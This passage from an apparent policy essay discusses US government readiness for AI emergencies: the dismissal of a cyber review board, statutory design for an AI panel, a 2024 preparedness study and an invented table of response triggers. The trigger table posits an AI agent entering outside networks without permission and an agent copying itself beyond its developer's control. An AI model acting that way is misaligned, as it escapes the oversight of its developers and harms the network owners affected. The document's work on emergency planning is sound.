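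At the end of 2024 the board began to examine Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, which had broken into several of the largest American telephone companies. In January 2025 Homeland Security dismissed its advisers, including the board's outside members, before they had published anything on the case. Other agencies kept investigating the intrusions, but the country lost the chance of a public account from people who hadn't been responsible for preventing them.

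Some people defended the dismissal. Some critics had objected that board members worked for competitors of the companies under investigation, and a new administration can reasonably want its own advisers. But the administration could have replaced members one at a time or let the existing ones finish their work. It is unclear whether the department has since appointed a new board or given the job to another body.

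A president can create a board by executive order in weeks, and the next president can end it just as quickly. A president needs Congress to abolish a board created by statute, but the statute gives the board's members less protection. The National AI Advisory Committee and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board were both created by statute, and both had empty seats in 2025.

A statute for an AI panel would therefore have to do more than establish it. Congress could give the panel its own budget, let members serve until their replacements arrive, and require any open inquiry to continue until it reports. That last rule would have covered the Salt Typhoon inquiry. Because passing a statute may take too long when a question is urgent, the government could start a panel by executive order and ask Congress to confirm it within a year.

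### Plans for an AI emergency

On the day of the dismissals, President Trump also revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers to report the results of their safety tests. Wasil and colleagues had relied on that requirement in their 2024 study of whether the American government could handle an AI emergency. They had also found that it didn't require a company to report a dangerous ability it noticed during development, outside a formal safety test.

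For each of its three main scenarios (loss of control, stolen model weights and a biological weapon), the paper covers how officials would find out, what they could do, and where the arrangements would break down. It divides the government's task into detection, escalation and response. Escalation is the least obvious of these. In one example, a junior official hears that a model has become very good at AI research and tells a superior, who doesn't see why that is dangerous and drops the matter. For stolen weights, response is nearly hopeless because nobody can take them back, so the paper recommends putting most of the effort into prevention.

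The method is good at finding gaps, but it gives no probabilities, so it can't show which gap to close first. Nine of the ten proposals concern arrangements inside the United States. The evidence of progress on drills and protecting model weights comes from *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*, a review by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, of the defence act passed in December 2024.

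| Proposal in 2024 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular government interviews with company researchers | No known programme |
| A hotline staffed by AI security experts | No known federal line; California's Senate Bill 53 requires a state reporting channel |
| Government auditors or inspectors inside companies | Companies have promised to hire outside auditors, who won't work for the government |
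| A permanent AI emergency office | None known; the Super Intelligence Force is temporary |
| More expertise on AI threats in government | Partly done, through CAISI and the TRAINS taskforce |
| Emergency plans with preset triggers | None published |
| Regular drills | Partly done; the defence act provides for exercises on cyber threats to defence companies |
| Security for model weights | Partly done; the act tells a Pentagon council to identify models that would be dangerous in an adversary's hands and plan how to protect them |
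| A clear division of duties between agencies | None published, though the Force is meant to coordinate them |

Many people were making similar proposals in 2024, so the partial successes don't show that officials acted on this study. Most of the measures that have advanced are ones an existing agency could add to its work. Proposals for a new office or for a regular government presence inside companies have made the least progress.

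### A trigger table

Wasil and colleagues suggest "triggers", findings agreed in advance that would set an emergency plan in motion, but they don't work any out. A panel could start by comparing what an action costs with what it would save. If a harm has probability p and would cause a loss L, and an action costing C would prevent a share e of that loss, the action is worth taking when

p > C / (e × L)

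Suppose an attack on water plants would cost $1 billion. Warning the plants would cost $2 million and prevent a tenth of the loss, so it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 2 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 2 per cent. Holding back the model that makes the attack possible would cost $150 million and prevent half the loss, so it is worthwhile only if the chance is above 150 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 30 per cent. A panel that put the chance at 5 per cent should recommend warning the plants but not holding back the model. Deaths are hard to include in this calculation, and elected officials would have to decide how much weight to give them.

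The table below uses the same principle, with invented thresholds. "Low" confidence means one test or one source, "moderate" means two sources that might share a mistake, and "high" means someone independent has confirmed the finding.

| Finding | Confidence needed | Recipient | Deadline | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an unreleased model, novices complete a harmless stand-in for a pathogen experiment twice as often as without it | Low | Director of CAISI | 14 days | Start a repeat trial with different testers; ask the developer to wait for the result |
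| The repeat trial gives the same result | High | National security adviser | 3 days | Ask the developer to restrict the model; if it refuses, decide in writing whether to use any legal power |
| A rival state is trying to steal a model's weights | Moderate | Director of the FBI | 24 hours | Warn the developer and help it reduce the number of people with access |
| An AI agent has entered an outside network without permission | High | Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | 24 hours | Warn the network's owner; ask the developer to save its logs and suspend similar tests |
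| An agent is copying itself and its developer can't stop it | Low | Duty officer in the White House Situation Room | 1 hour | Call the developer and the companies whose computers it is using; open the emergency plan |

Low confidence is enough to act on in the runaway agent case because the response takes only an hour of telephone calls, while a day's delay might be impossible to make up. The novice trial has two stages because tests give false alarms. If testers run 100 such trials a year and 5 per cent wrongly show a danger, the director of CAISI gets five false alarms a year. If an independent repeat has the same error rate, an average of only one false alarm every four years reaches the national security adviser.

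Each recipient would have to agree to the row in advance, name a deputy and set aside the money. The word "ask" appears in much of the table because the federal government has no general power to stop a company from releasing a model. Filling in the table would show officials where they need such a power while they still have time to seek it.

### Do triggers tie a government's hands?

Officials have good reasons to dislike committing in advance to act when a threshold is crossed. An emergency may not match any of the listed conditions, and a developer that knows the threshold can aim to stay just below it. A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. In June 2009 the World Health Organization declared a new flu a pandemic because of how far it had spread, since its definition did not consider severity. Several European governments had vaccine contracts that took effect on the declaration.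 The flu turned out milder than they had feared, and they were left with millions of unwanted doses.

Those contracts committed governments to a large purchase, while the table mostly commits officials to warning someone, repeating a test or making a decision by a certain time. A recipient could decline to act, but would have to explain why in writing before the deadline and send a copy to the panel and to a cleared member of Congress. The Killian panel's recommendations worked much the same way, since agencies had to answer by May but could say no.

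Setting a threshold for action in advance is partly meant to limit officials' freedom. An official who first considers whether to act on the day of a finding will hear from a company with a launch planned for next week and from colleagues worried about losing the lead to China. A threshold chosen months earlier, before anyone knew which company it would affect, is harder to relax. The official can still override it, but has to explain the decision, if only to a few people.

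To limit gaming, government testers should choose their own tasks and change them often, and the panel should be able to send any recipient a finding that fits no row. The panel should also set every row to expire, perhaps after six months, unless someone renews it. A threshold based on what novices could do with the models of early 2026 may already be too high or too low.
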